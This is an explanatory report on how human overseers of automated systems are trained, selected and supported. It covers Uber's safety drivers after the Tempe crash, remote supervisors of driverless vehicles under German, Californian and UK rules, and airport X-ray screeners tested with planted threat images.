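A safety driver needs to know where hazards are likely to appear, scan those places, and take control smoothly. Drivers can practise these skills on a closed course or in a simulator. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that as participants went through more test events, they became quicker to look at a dangerous oncoming car and less likely to react to a pedestrian who approached from the left but never stepped out. The weaker reaction to the pedestrian could be better judgment or the beginning of complacency, and the difference would be visible only if a pedestrian stepped out.

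Good results in a simulator may not carry over to the road. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, which studied failures that come without warning, lists reasons its participants may have noticed them unusually fast: there was no traffic, there were few distractions, and failures happened repeatedly. The simulator's lack of sound and movement may have made them slower to notice. A real safety driver can go weeks without a serious failure, so a training course full of failures teaches the right response but misleads drivers about how often they will need it.

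Sustained attention seems harder to train. Klein and Feltmate recount a 1961 symposium discussion in which a participant reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones as they practiced from day to day. The psychologist Donald Broadbent interpreted this as a rise in sensitivity. Practice can therefore make observers better at spotting the target without necessarily slowing the decline in their performance during each watch. Mackworth urged people to concentrate and their performance did not improve, which suggests that a lecture on complacency will achieve little by itself.

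An alternative is to select people who are naturally good at watching. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* describes Mackworth's clock test as a way to recruit suitable radar personnel, but adds that even highly motivated people struggled to keep their attention high for two hours. Uber's entry requirements covered age, driving experience and traffic violations, and did not include a test of attention. Such a test would have to be long, because most of the decline in attention comes after the first ten minutes. Even a long test would poorly predict how applicants will behave alone after dozens of laps of the same route, because they would know someone was assessing them.

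### Breaks, partners and cameras

Breaks have better experimental support than either training or selection. In one early study that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a clock-like device while responding to flashes of light. Their detection rate fell and their reactions slowed over time, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

Uber's limits were much looser than that. Before the crash, its safety drivers could drive for four and a half hours before a compulsory break. Afterwards, the company limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. This probably reduces fatigue, but if detection declines most in the first half hour, a break after two hours comes late. The new limits would have made no difference to Vasquez, who had been driving for about 45 minutes at the time of the crash.

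A second person in the car can take over some of the work and watch for hazards the driver misses. The NTSB adds that a colleague's presence reminds the driver of their responsibilities. That may be the greater benefit, because a driver is unlikely to watch television for 40 minutes beside a colleague who knows it is a dismissal offence. The second person is only a partial safeguard against missed hazards, because their main task of recording events takes their eyes off the road and they face the same monotony as the driver.

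Uber's new camera system directly addressed the behaviour that preceded the crash by monitoring the driver's gaze. It sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The chime alone might not have saved Herzberg, because Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact and, by the NTSB's calculation, the car needed full braking about two seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her one second to look up, understand the scene and brake, and a chime after four seconds would have left her no time.

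The reports to supervisors are probably more valuable. Vasquez's 26.5-second glance came more than 23 minutes before the crash, and reports of similar glances on earlier shifts would have given Uber a reason to intervene weeks before. Regular reports also give drivers feedback on their performance, which was one of the few things that helped Mackworth's observers.

Cameras can measure where someone is looking more easily than whether they are paying attention, and a driver whose mind has wandered may still be looking at the road. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes four algorithms that tried to detect distraction from glances, speed, steering and similar data. The algorithms identified the driver's state correctly only about half the time when there was no distraction, and the accuracy of one fell to 30% under high distraction.

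When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had introduced two-person crews, gaze monitoring, shorter shifts and a new training course. It had also turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on, removed the one-second delay and cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph. With so many changes, it is hard to say how much any one of them contributed to safety. The lower speed alone could explain any improvement in Uber's record.

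### Standards before and after the crash

SAE International, which sets engineering standards, issued guidance on safety drivers, J3018, in March 2015, before Herzberg died. It covers the training and supervision of people who test prototype automated vehicles, and recommends moving to more complex roads in stages. It was voluntary, and the NTSB describes it as intermediate in detail. SAE has since revised it. In November 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, added a best practice for selecting, training and supervising test drivers.

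Uber's revised course gave operators at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they could operate a test car. It covered distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres, the limitations of the driving system and communication between the two people in the car. Operators had to pass written and driving tests and recertify every year. Uber also made each of them sign the phone policy separately, which had previously been part of a longer booklet.

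State rules varied widely. In 2019 California required specialised training for safety drivers, while Arizona still had no specific requirements for testing with a person in the car. Pennsylvania's guidance, which officials wrote with the Tempe crash in mind, asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two people or one person with enhanced training. Research on vigilance gives little reason to think that extra training can replace a second person. All the companies testing in Pennsylvania at the time used two people.

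More recent services have changed where the overseer sits. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor has to stay as alert as Vasquez was supposed to, but has no steering wheel or brake pedal. This reduces what Sterz and colleagues call the overseer's causal power. A monitor who notices a hazard in time may still be unable to steer around it, so training in emergency manoeuvres is of limited use. Other companies have moved supervision out of the car.

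### Whose failure was it?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency. They also included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

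Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday, the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen eventually after Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

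There is a good case for holding Vasquez responsible. She knew about the phone ban, had the training to recognise the hazard, and would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. Dull work can make an overseer lose the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require, but boredom is a weaker excuse here because the show started playing before the car had reached the road.

But the crash may not have been only one person's failure. Uber had already caught 18 other safety drivers using phones, although it rarely checked. If it had replaced Vasquez, the next driver would also have worked alone in the same car, with the same small chance of being caught using a phone. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

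Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the investigators contradicted themselves by describing an inevitable loss of vigilance and then naming the driver as the probable cause. The NTSB did write that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But "inevitable" is too strong a word for what Vasquez did. At the end of their 40 minutes, the simulator participants still detected about 70% as many hazards as at the start. The research predicts that a safety driver will miss more hazards as time passes, which is different from looking away for a third of the trip.

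No training could have made the safety driver's role safe as Uber had designed it. The system gave no useful warning, held off braking in an emergency and relied on one person to notice everything, while Uber seldom checked whether that person was watching. More instruction about jaywalkers would not have helped, because Vasquez already knew about them.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine notes that human operators have successfully intervened when automated cars were heading into danger, but it also cites the Tempe crash to argue that effective oversight may not always be possible. Training teaches a safety driver to recognise a hazard and stop the car. Whether the driver is looking when the hazard appears depends much more on how long they have to keep watch, whether a colleague is with them and how likely a supervisor is to notice inattention. Even good drivers will sometimes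 miss something, so the car also has to be able to brake without them.

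## Remote supervisors of driverless vehicles

When a driverless taxi gets stuck, nobody on board can take the wheel, so a person elsewhere has to help it over a data link. In most of the United States, companies choose and train these people as they see fit. Germany's Road Traffic Act, by contrast, has required a "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*) for driverless vehicles since 2021, and an ordinance specifies the education, training and personal record that the supervisor must have.

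### The German technical supervisor

The Act gives the supervisor four tasks. One is to decide whether the vehicle may break a traffic rule to pass an obstacle, such as a broken-down lorry beside a solid white line. The vehicle stops, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough and it would not endanger traffic. The supervisor must also switch off automated driving at once when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, assess the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and contact the passengers whenever the vehicle enters a "minimal-risk state", usually a stop in a safe place.

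Each task starts with a signal from the vehicle, so the supervisor, unlike Uber's safety driver, does not have to watch the road continuously. The vigilance decrement therefore matters less. But the supervisor may know nothing about the scene when the signal arrives and has to understand it quickly.

In Germany, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) sets the qualifications for remote supervisors. A supervisor needs an engineering degree or a vocational qualification as a state-certified technician. The accepted subjects are mechanical, automotive, electrical and aerospace engineering, but not computer science. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's training on the vehicle, hold a driving licence for its class, and be reliable. Evidence of reliability includes a certificate of conduct and extracts from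 the driving registers, and anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible.

Supervisors may use assistants if the vehicle's keeper, typically the operating company, agrees. Assistants need no degree, but they must have worked for at least three years in transport or with motor vehicles. They train with the manufacturer at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical test on handling simulated malfunctions. The ordinance does not expressly require supervisors to take a practical test or retrain every year.

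Engineering knowledge is most useful after a vehicle has entered the minimal-risk state. Before ending that state, the supervisor must investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If the cause was a defect, the supervisor must drive the vehicle manually until the defect is fixed. A vehicle that endangers traffic must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor then investigates using the stored data. The industry association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), wants the duty to clear the road to be interpreted more practically, in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles.

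Staffing is also a condition of the operating permit. The authority approves a route or area only if the operator has suitable people, and must revoke the approval if the operator no longer has them. This gives officials something definite to check, whereas the EU AI Act refers only to "necessary competence".

### Driving from a distance and giving advice

A technical supervisor normally provides remote assistance, which means approving a manoeuvre that the vehicle then carries out. The vehicle signals when it needs help but keeps control. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. Germany regulates remote driving in a separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. The ordinance treats the person at the controls as the driver, who needs a driving licence and training in remote driving, but no engineering degree.

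*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) sets out the steps of remote driving as experts described them. When the vehicle cannot continue, it brings itself to a safe state and notifies the operator, who assesses the situation and sends driving commands. The vehicle can intervene if something goes wrong. Once the vehicle is past the difficulty, the operator guides it back to a safe state and asks it to resume driving itself. One expert said that remote driving pays only if operators use their waiting time for other work, such as monitoring the fleet. An operator may therefore have to leave that work and start driving at short notice.

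Some companies combine remote advice with remote driving. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the self-driving truck company Aurora that its staff can only advise. Tesla wrote to Markey that its staff normally advise, but may drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph when everything else has failed. Waymo wrote that its staff cannot drive cars remotely. It has a tool with which a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but has never used it outside training.

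Both jobs require several skills:

- **Understanding the scene.** A remote driver has to keep track of everything near the vehicle. A remote assistant needs to understand enough to answer one question, often within seconds.
- **Coping with delay.** A remote driver steers by images that are already out of date. An assistant has to consider whether the scene has changed since the request.
- **Switching vehicles.** An assistant may face a new street and a new problem with every request. A remote driver switches less often but has to adjust to each vehicle's speed, position and handling.
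- **Refusing and stopping.** A remote driver must stop if the picture or connection deteriorates. An assistant must reject an unsafe proposal, or keep the vehicle waiting when the images do not settle the question.
- **Dealing with people.** Both may have to follow a police officer's directions or reassure passengers while working out what has happened.

### How quickly people grasp a scene on a screen

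Psychologists call an operator's understanding of a situation "situation awareness" and divide it into three levels. As *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) explains, the operator first perceives the road, signs and other people, then understands what they mean for the vehicle, and finally predicts what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who has not noticed a pedestrian cannot predict that the pedestrian will cross.

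In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road and estimated the cars' relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

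A remote assistant may be able to tell within ten seconds that a lane is blocked, but need longer to judge whether there is a safe gap in moving traffic. These times come from clips that were simpler than a city street and participants who had no special training, so they are only a rough guide. An earlier study cited in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* found that people watching remote video were poor at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

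Delay makes remote driving harder still. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 13 feet at 30 mph but just over 4 feet at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, which is a good reason for the limit. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes steering and speed-control assistance systems that researchers have developed to compensate for delay and poor awareness.

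Delay matters less in remote assistance than in remote driving because the vehicle keeps monitoring the road while it waits for an answer. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, both much shorter than the seconds an agent needs to read and answer a request. Markey's office argues that even small delays could matter in an emergency, but acknowledges that no research has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

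### How many vehicles one person can handle

Giving each person more vehicles eventually worsens performance. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that otherwise flew themselves. With 16, participants performed significantly worse and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance declines markedly once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. Road vehicles pose different problems, but the share of time an operator is busy probably matters more than the number of vehicles.

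Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, but the ratio doesn't show how many vehicles each agent handles, because agents take requests from a common pool, some vehicles are off the road, and the 70 include an emergency team. In its letter to Markey, Waymo treated its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

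Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the vehicles need help. If all 3,000 were on the road and each needed one minute of an agent's time per hour, the agents would have 3,000 minutes of work per hour and 4,200 minutes available, so they would be busy 71% of the time. If each vehicle needed half a minute, they would be busy 36% of the time. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot make this calculation with real numbers.

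Averages also hide surges in requests for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo later acknowledged that the requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to congestion. An operator therefore needs enough trained people to handle such surges, or vehicles that need less help.

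### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four human drivers passed the bus before the agent answered "No", and the car then drove past it too. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), records no crash or injuries and gives no reason for the agent's mistake.

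The companies' main assurance is that the vehicle will reject dangerous advice. That may work when an agent suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist on it. It works less well when the car sends the agent a factual question it cannot reliably answer itself, because it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. In this case, the car had stopped correctly, and the agent's answer led it to commit a traffic violation.

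Markey's office cites the incident in a report that also criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, who hold Philippine driving licences. But the agent who answered was in Novi, Michigan, so the incident is better evidence for testing how agents handle particular questions than for banning overseas staff.

### Rules in California and the United Kingdom

California adopted detailed rules for remote staff in April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which applies to test vehicles, a remote driver needs a state permit and must have held a driving licence for three years. The driver must have no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured someone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and the required training. According to Sidley's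 *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the original proposal would have required permits for assistants too.

Neither remote drivers nor remote assistants need a degree. The company must train and assess them on the driving system, its remote tools and when to escalate a problem, and certify them separately for each type of task. Companies write their own tests, and the rules set no common pass mark. Both drivers and assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle and follow instructions from emergency services. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.

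The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operating company to detect and respond to problems during a journey when nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle. The Act does not list qualifications for the company's staff and leaves the details to regulations. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that the government prohibit remote driving from abroad until international agreements make enforcement possible.

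### What companies have disclosed

According to the letters to Markey, Waymo's emergency team, which responds to collisions and deals with police, works only in the United States.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Training and testing | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Simulations of recorded events, a test for each type of request, recertification every six months | Shifts of about nine hours |
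| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Classroom and in-car training, simulated cases, approval by a team leader | Typically 7.5 hours of active work |
| Motional | Las Vegas | About 60 days, including closed-course and supervised practice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | Simulations and scored assessments, then supervised work with real vehicles | Just under 7 hours of active work, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes |
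| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Courses, shadowing, practice and skill assessments | 12-hour shifts with breaks |

Waymo also tests applicants' colour vision and spatial recognition. It measures agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional records how long its agents take to resolve a request. Quick responses matter when a car is blocking a road, but a time target could discourage an agent from taking a second look at a school bus.

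### Does an engineering degree help?

Germany's formal requirements have advantages. An authority can check a degree before the first vehicle goes into service, and a company cannot quietly lower the standard when it is short of staff. Engineering is also relevant to some of the work. A supervisor deciding whether a faulty sensor made a vehicle stop should know how sensors fail.

Much of the work consists of tasks like those of Waymo's agents, who check whether a car is clean or occupied and suggest paths around obstacles. Recognising the signals on a school bus takes good eyesight, knowledge of the traffic rules and the patience to look carefully, none of which a degree in mechanical engineering guarantees. Requiring such a degree also excludes people who may be very good at the task, such as experienced dispatchers or bus drivers.

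The German ordinance partly addresses this objection by allowing assistants without degrees to release manoeuvres. Their yearly test includes simulated malfunctions, which makes it much closer to the job than a degree. It would make sense to require that test of everyone who releases manoeuvres, including supervisors, and to keep the engineering requirement only for the person who investigates why a vehicle stopped.

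A practical test provides weaker evidence than real requests would, because candidates know that something is about to go wrong. Waymo and Tesla already audit samples of their agents' work, and May Mobility turns badly handled requests into training simulations. But none of the seven companies gave Markey an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often their certified agents answer wrongly, or whether German engineers would do better.

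## Airport X-ray screeners and planted test images

Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for hours and almost never see a bomb. When a screener misses something, usually nobody finds out, because few of the items that get through are ever used. Airports therefore plant pictures of weapons and bombs in the images of real bags and record whether the screener reacts, a technique called threat image projection (TIP). This gives employers a record of how often each screener gets the answer wrong. The robotaxi companies did not disclose a comparable record to Senator Markey.

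The idea of planting test images is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. For most of the history of threat image projection (TIP), screeners searched the images unaided. Many now also judge alarms from detection software, which makes them overseers of an AI system.

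### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of TIP results from the cabin baggage checkpoints of a European airport. The procedure there was as follows:

1. The screener logs in with a personal ID and starts inspecting passengers' bags.
2. The software picks a small share of the bags, 2.9% at this airport. It takes a prohibited item at random from a library of X-ray images and inserts it at a random position in the image of the real bag. Nothing on the screen reveals this.
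3. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, they press a button.
4. A message appears immediately, showing whether the item was a planted one. Screeners also get a message when they miss a planted item.
5. After finding a planted item, the screener inspects the same bag again without it. If the software had planted nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
6. The system adds the result to the screener's record. The usual score is the hit rate for planted items.

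EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

A better version of the test is possible with hold baggage, because its screeners often sit where they cannot see the bags. The software can show them an image of an entire bag that doesn't exist, whereas a checkpoint screener would notice that no bag matched the image. Some of these nonexistent bags can be harmless, so the test can measure false alarms as well as hits.

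### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage screening task. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

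This effect differs from the vigilance decrement, which sets in over the course of a watch, and it arises in a different kind of task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in classic vigilance experiments soon disappears, whereas a bag stays on the screen until the screener moves on. The screener can therefore miss a target by giving up too early. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide more quickly that no target is there. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall, which indicates a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

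A change of criterion can make a screener miss many more threats without any loss of skill. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 3, detects 93% of threats and wrongly stops 6.4% of harmless bags. If the screener becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm and d′ stays at 3, the hit rate could drop to 70% and the false alarm rate to 0.7%. Misses would rise from 7% to 30%, as in Wolfe's experiment, and the queue would move faster because fewer bags would be stopped.

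*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues published the TSA study in 2013. In it, 125 newly trained officers searched simulated bags and detected more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. Because these officers were new, the study does not show how much years of experience might help.

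The size of the problem at real checkpoints is harder to establish. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from covert tests at American airports in 2015. Testers tried to get prohibited items through the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the figure is not the miss rate of people looking at X-ray images.

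Wolfe and colleagues also tested seven remedies in the laboratory, such as making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Threat image projection (TIP) also combines extra targets with feedback, but it spreads the targets out instead of concentrating them in bursts. Laboratory participants still miss many targets when the rate is as low as 2.9%, so TIP probably weakens the low-prevalence effect without removing it.

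### Training, tests and time limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) defines competency as "being able to demonstrate suitable knowledge and skills". The AI Act has no such definition. Under the regulation, screeners must, among other things, be able to interpret images correctly and know the equipment's capabilities and limitations and how human behaviour can affect security performance. They need theoretical, practical and on-the-job training before working unsupervised.

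The certification rules became stricter on 1 January 2026 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025). A new X-ray screener must now pass three tests:

- **Knowledge.** A written test or panel interview covers the theory needed for the job.
- **Practice.** The candidate demonstrates the tasks they will perform.
- **Image interpretation.** A standardised test uses images of varying difficulty, covering every category of prohibited item relevant to the job.

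Screeners must recertify at least every three years, and an evaluation of their performance at work can then replace the practical test. If they fail to recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, they lose the right to screen. An organisation that certifies screeners for the authority must be independent of their employers and instructors, whereas the robotaxi companies write and mark their own tests. The authority may still let an instructor run the practical test under its supervision.

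Between certifications, screeners need at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, preferably spread over the period. The main option uses a library of at least 1,000 images showing 250 different threat items from various angles. Threat image projection (TIP) can replace these sessions if its library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 items and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment.

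The published rules contain no common pass mark, and each country standardises its own certification. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, planned to start work in 2026 on how to score image tests, according to its *New guidance reinforces aviation security training* (2025).

Screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. This limit is much stricter than Uber's were for its safety drivers. It applies to both cabin and hold baggage, but only when the flow of images is uninterrupted. Even 20 minutes may be too long at busy times. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of TIP results that found screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

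American law puts more emphasis on hours of instruction. Under the Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001, a screener must complete 40 hours of classroom instruction or an equivalent programme, complete 60 hours of on-the-job training, and then pass an examination. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must evaluate each screener every year. A screener who fails an operational test may not resume the tested task before completing remedial training. The TSA also uses threat image projection (TIP).

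### What screeners learn and what they bring with them

Some objects look very different in an X-ray image than in real life, and others look like something harmless. An untrained person may recognise a gun from the side but not the parts of a homemade bomb. People can learn to recognise these objects. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies which found that screeners need initial and regular computer-based training to reach and maintain a high detection rate. One widely used program, X-Ray Tutor, adjusts its difficulty as the individual improves. Schwaninger and Wales found that screeners' performance had improved after a year of computer-based training.

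In an American experiment, *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley and colleagues (2004) recorded people's eye movements as they searched X-ray images for knives in five sessions. Practice made the participants better at detecting knives, but only because they got better at recognising a knife once they had looked at it. They did not scan the bags any more effectively. Their performance also worsened when the experimenters introduced unfamiliar knives, which supports the EU's requirement of many different items.

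Even a familiar item is hard to find in an X-ray image when it is rotated, other objects overlap it, or the bag is cluttered. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, report that these factors affect novices and experts to a similar degree, and that people in both groups differ greatly in how well they cope. They conclude that coping depends more on fairly stable visual abilities than on training.

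If that is right, airports should test for these abilities before hiring. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) describes a test designed for this purpose. Applicants look at 256 X-ray images, half of which contain a gun or a knife. The images vary in rotation, overlap and clutter. The test requires little specialist knowledge because most people know the shapes of guns and knives. CASRA (2012) reports that people who scored higher on the test later detected more TIP images at work.

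The division between learned and stable skill is not absolute, because Hardmeier and colleagues say that training can partly improve the ability to cope with rotation, overlap and clutter. Comparing novices with experts also cannot show how much a particular person would gain from practice. Much of this research comes from one Swiss group that has also developed tests and training software for screeners. Still, it supports selecting people who can find a familiar shape in a crowded image, then teaching them the unfamiliar shapes. EU rules already require employers to assess applicants' abilities and aptitudes, but do not prescribe this test.

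### How many planted images make a fair score

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck, because the software may show one screener a gun in an empty bag and another a knife behind a laptop. Even if all the images were equally difficult, a screener who detects 80% of them in the long run would often score anywhere from 72% to 88% on 100 of them.

Psychologists measure this problem by reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variation is real and 30% is error. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

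Their data came from 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. To estimate reliability, they divided each screener's results into two comparable halves and checked how closely the two hit rates agreed across screeners. They then tested whether a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, correctly describes how reliability grows with the number of images:

r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

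Here r₁ is the reliability of the original sample and r₂ is the reliability of a sample k times as large. The formula fitted well. In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7. A sample of 357 images is 3.84 times as large, so its reliability by the formula is (3.84 × 0.7) / (1 + 2.84 × 0.7) = 0.9.

About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. At this airport's rate of planting, a screener would see that many in about 3,400 bags. Later, hit rates rose and bunched near the top, so the test distinguished less well between screeners. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. None had seen the 728 needed for 0.9. An airport that used those six-month scores to decide whom to retrain would have risked choosing some of the wrong people.

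Earlier results show how much the reliability of screeners' scores depends on the images. Hofer and Schwaninger studied 333 cabin baggage screeners for seven months and found that scores from different periods correlated at 0.58 at most, too low for judging individuals. The image library was easy, and nearly all the screeners did very well. For 74 hold baggage screeners, the correlation between scores on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The hold baggage test showed 64 bombs, each in eight bags of differing difficulty, and the same bags without the bomb.

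A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues also compared TIP results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners passed 79% of these tests. Those with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. TIP scores therefore give some indication of screeners' ability to find real objects, but they overstate it, because hit rates were higher for planted images than in covert tests.

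### The limits of planted images

Some planted images look artificial, so a screener may learn to spot their flaws instead of the weapon. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated images for visual flaws and implausible scenarios, and judged about a third to be unrealistic.

Screeners may also remember the items. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether hit rates rose over the four years because screeners became more skilled or because they had seen the images before. Familiarity is plausible because the airport's two libraries held roughly 500 items in all (about 1,000 images each, with four views of every item), and the average screener received 345 planted images every six months. At that rate, a screener would have seen each item more than once a year. The airport replaced at least 10% of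 the images annually. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

Cabin baggage TIP does not give a proper false-alarm rate, because an alarm on a bag with no planted image may be a mistake or may be a correct response to a real prohibited item, such as a large bottle of water. Hofer and Schwaninger found that individual screeners raised such alarms on between 0% and 19% of bags. A screener who raises alarms readily can therefore have a higher hit rate than a colleague who is better at telling threats from harmless items. In separate work, they recommend that certification, TIP and training use measures such as d′ instead of the hit rate alone.

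Planting threat images also makes threats seem more common, which should make screeners search more thoroughly. But a screener who gets used to every threat being planted may assume that a bag is safe after being told that nothing was projected. Covert tests with real objects counteract that habit and also cover hand searches, so Buser and colleagues advise against replacing covert tests with threat image projection (TIP).

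The evidence that TIP measures screeners' performance is stronger than the evidence that it makes them better at finding real threats. In a related field, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. Neither TIP nor training can include a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. A high score shows that a screener can find the kinds of items in the library, but McCarley's results with unfamiliar knives suggest that some of this skill will not carry over to new kinds.

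### When software raises the alarm

Explosives detection systems have long marked suspicious areas in X-ray images. Newer software, called automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS), uses AI to find knives, guns and other objects. Frankfurt Airport began deploying it in January 2026, and security staff there still make the final decision, according to *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* (Bielby, 2026). The EU AI Act mostly leaves aviation security equipment to aviation law, so the rules for screeners matter more here than the Act's requirement that overseers be competent.

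Most alarms will be false even if the software is good. Suppose that one bag in 1,000 contains a prohibited item, and that the software flags 90% of those bags and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 bags, it will flag nine of the ten with prohibited items and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. A screener who has cleared fifty false alarms in a row has good reason to expect another, and may dismiss a correct alarm.

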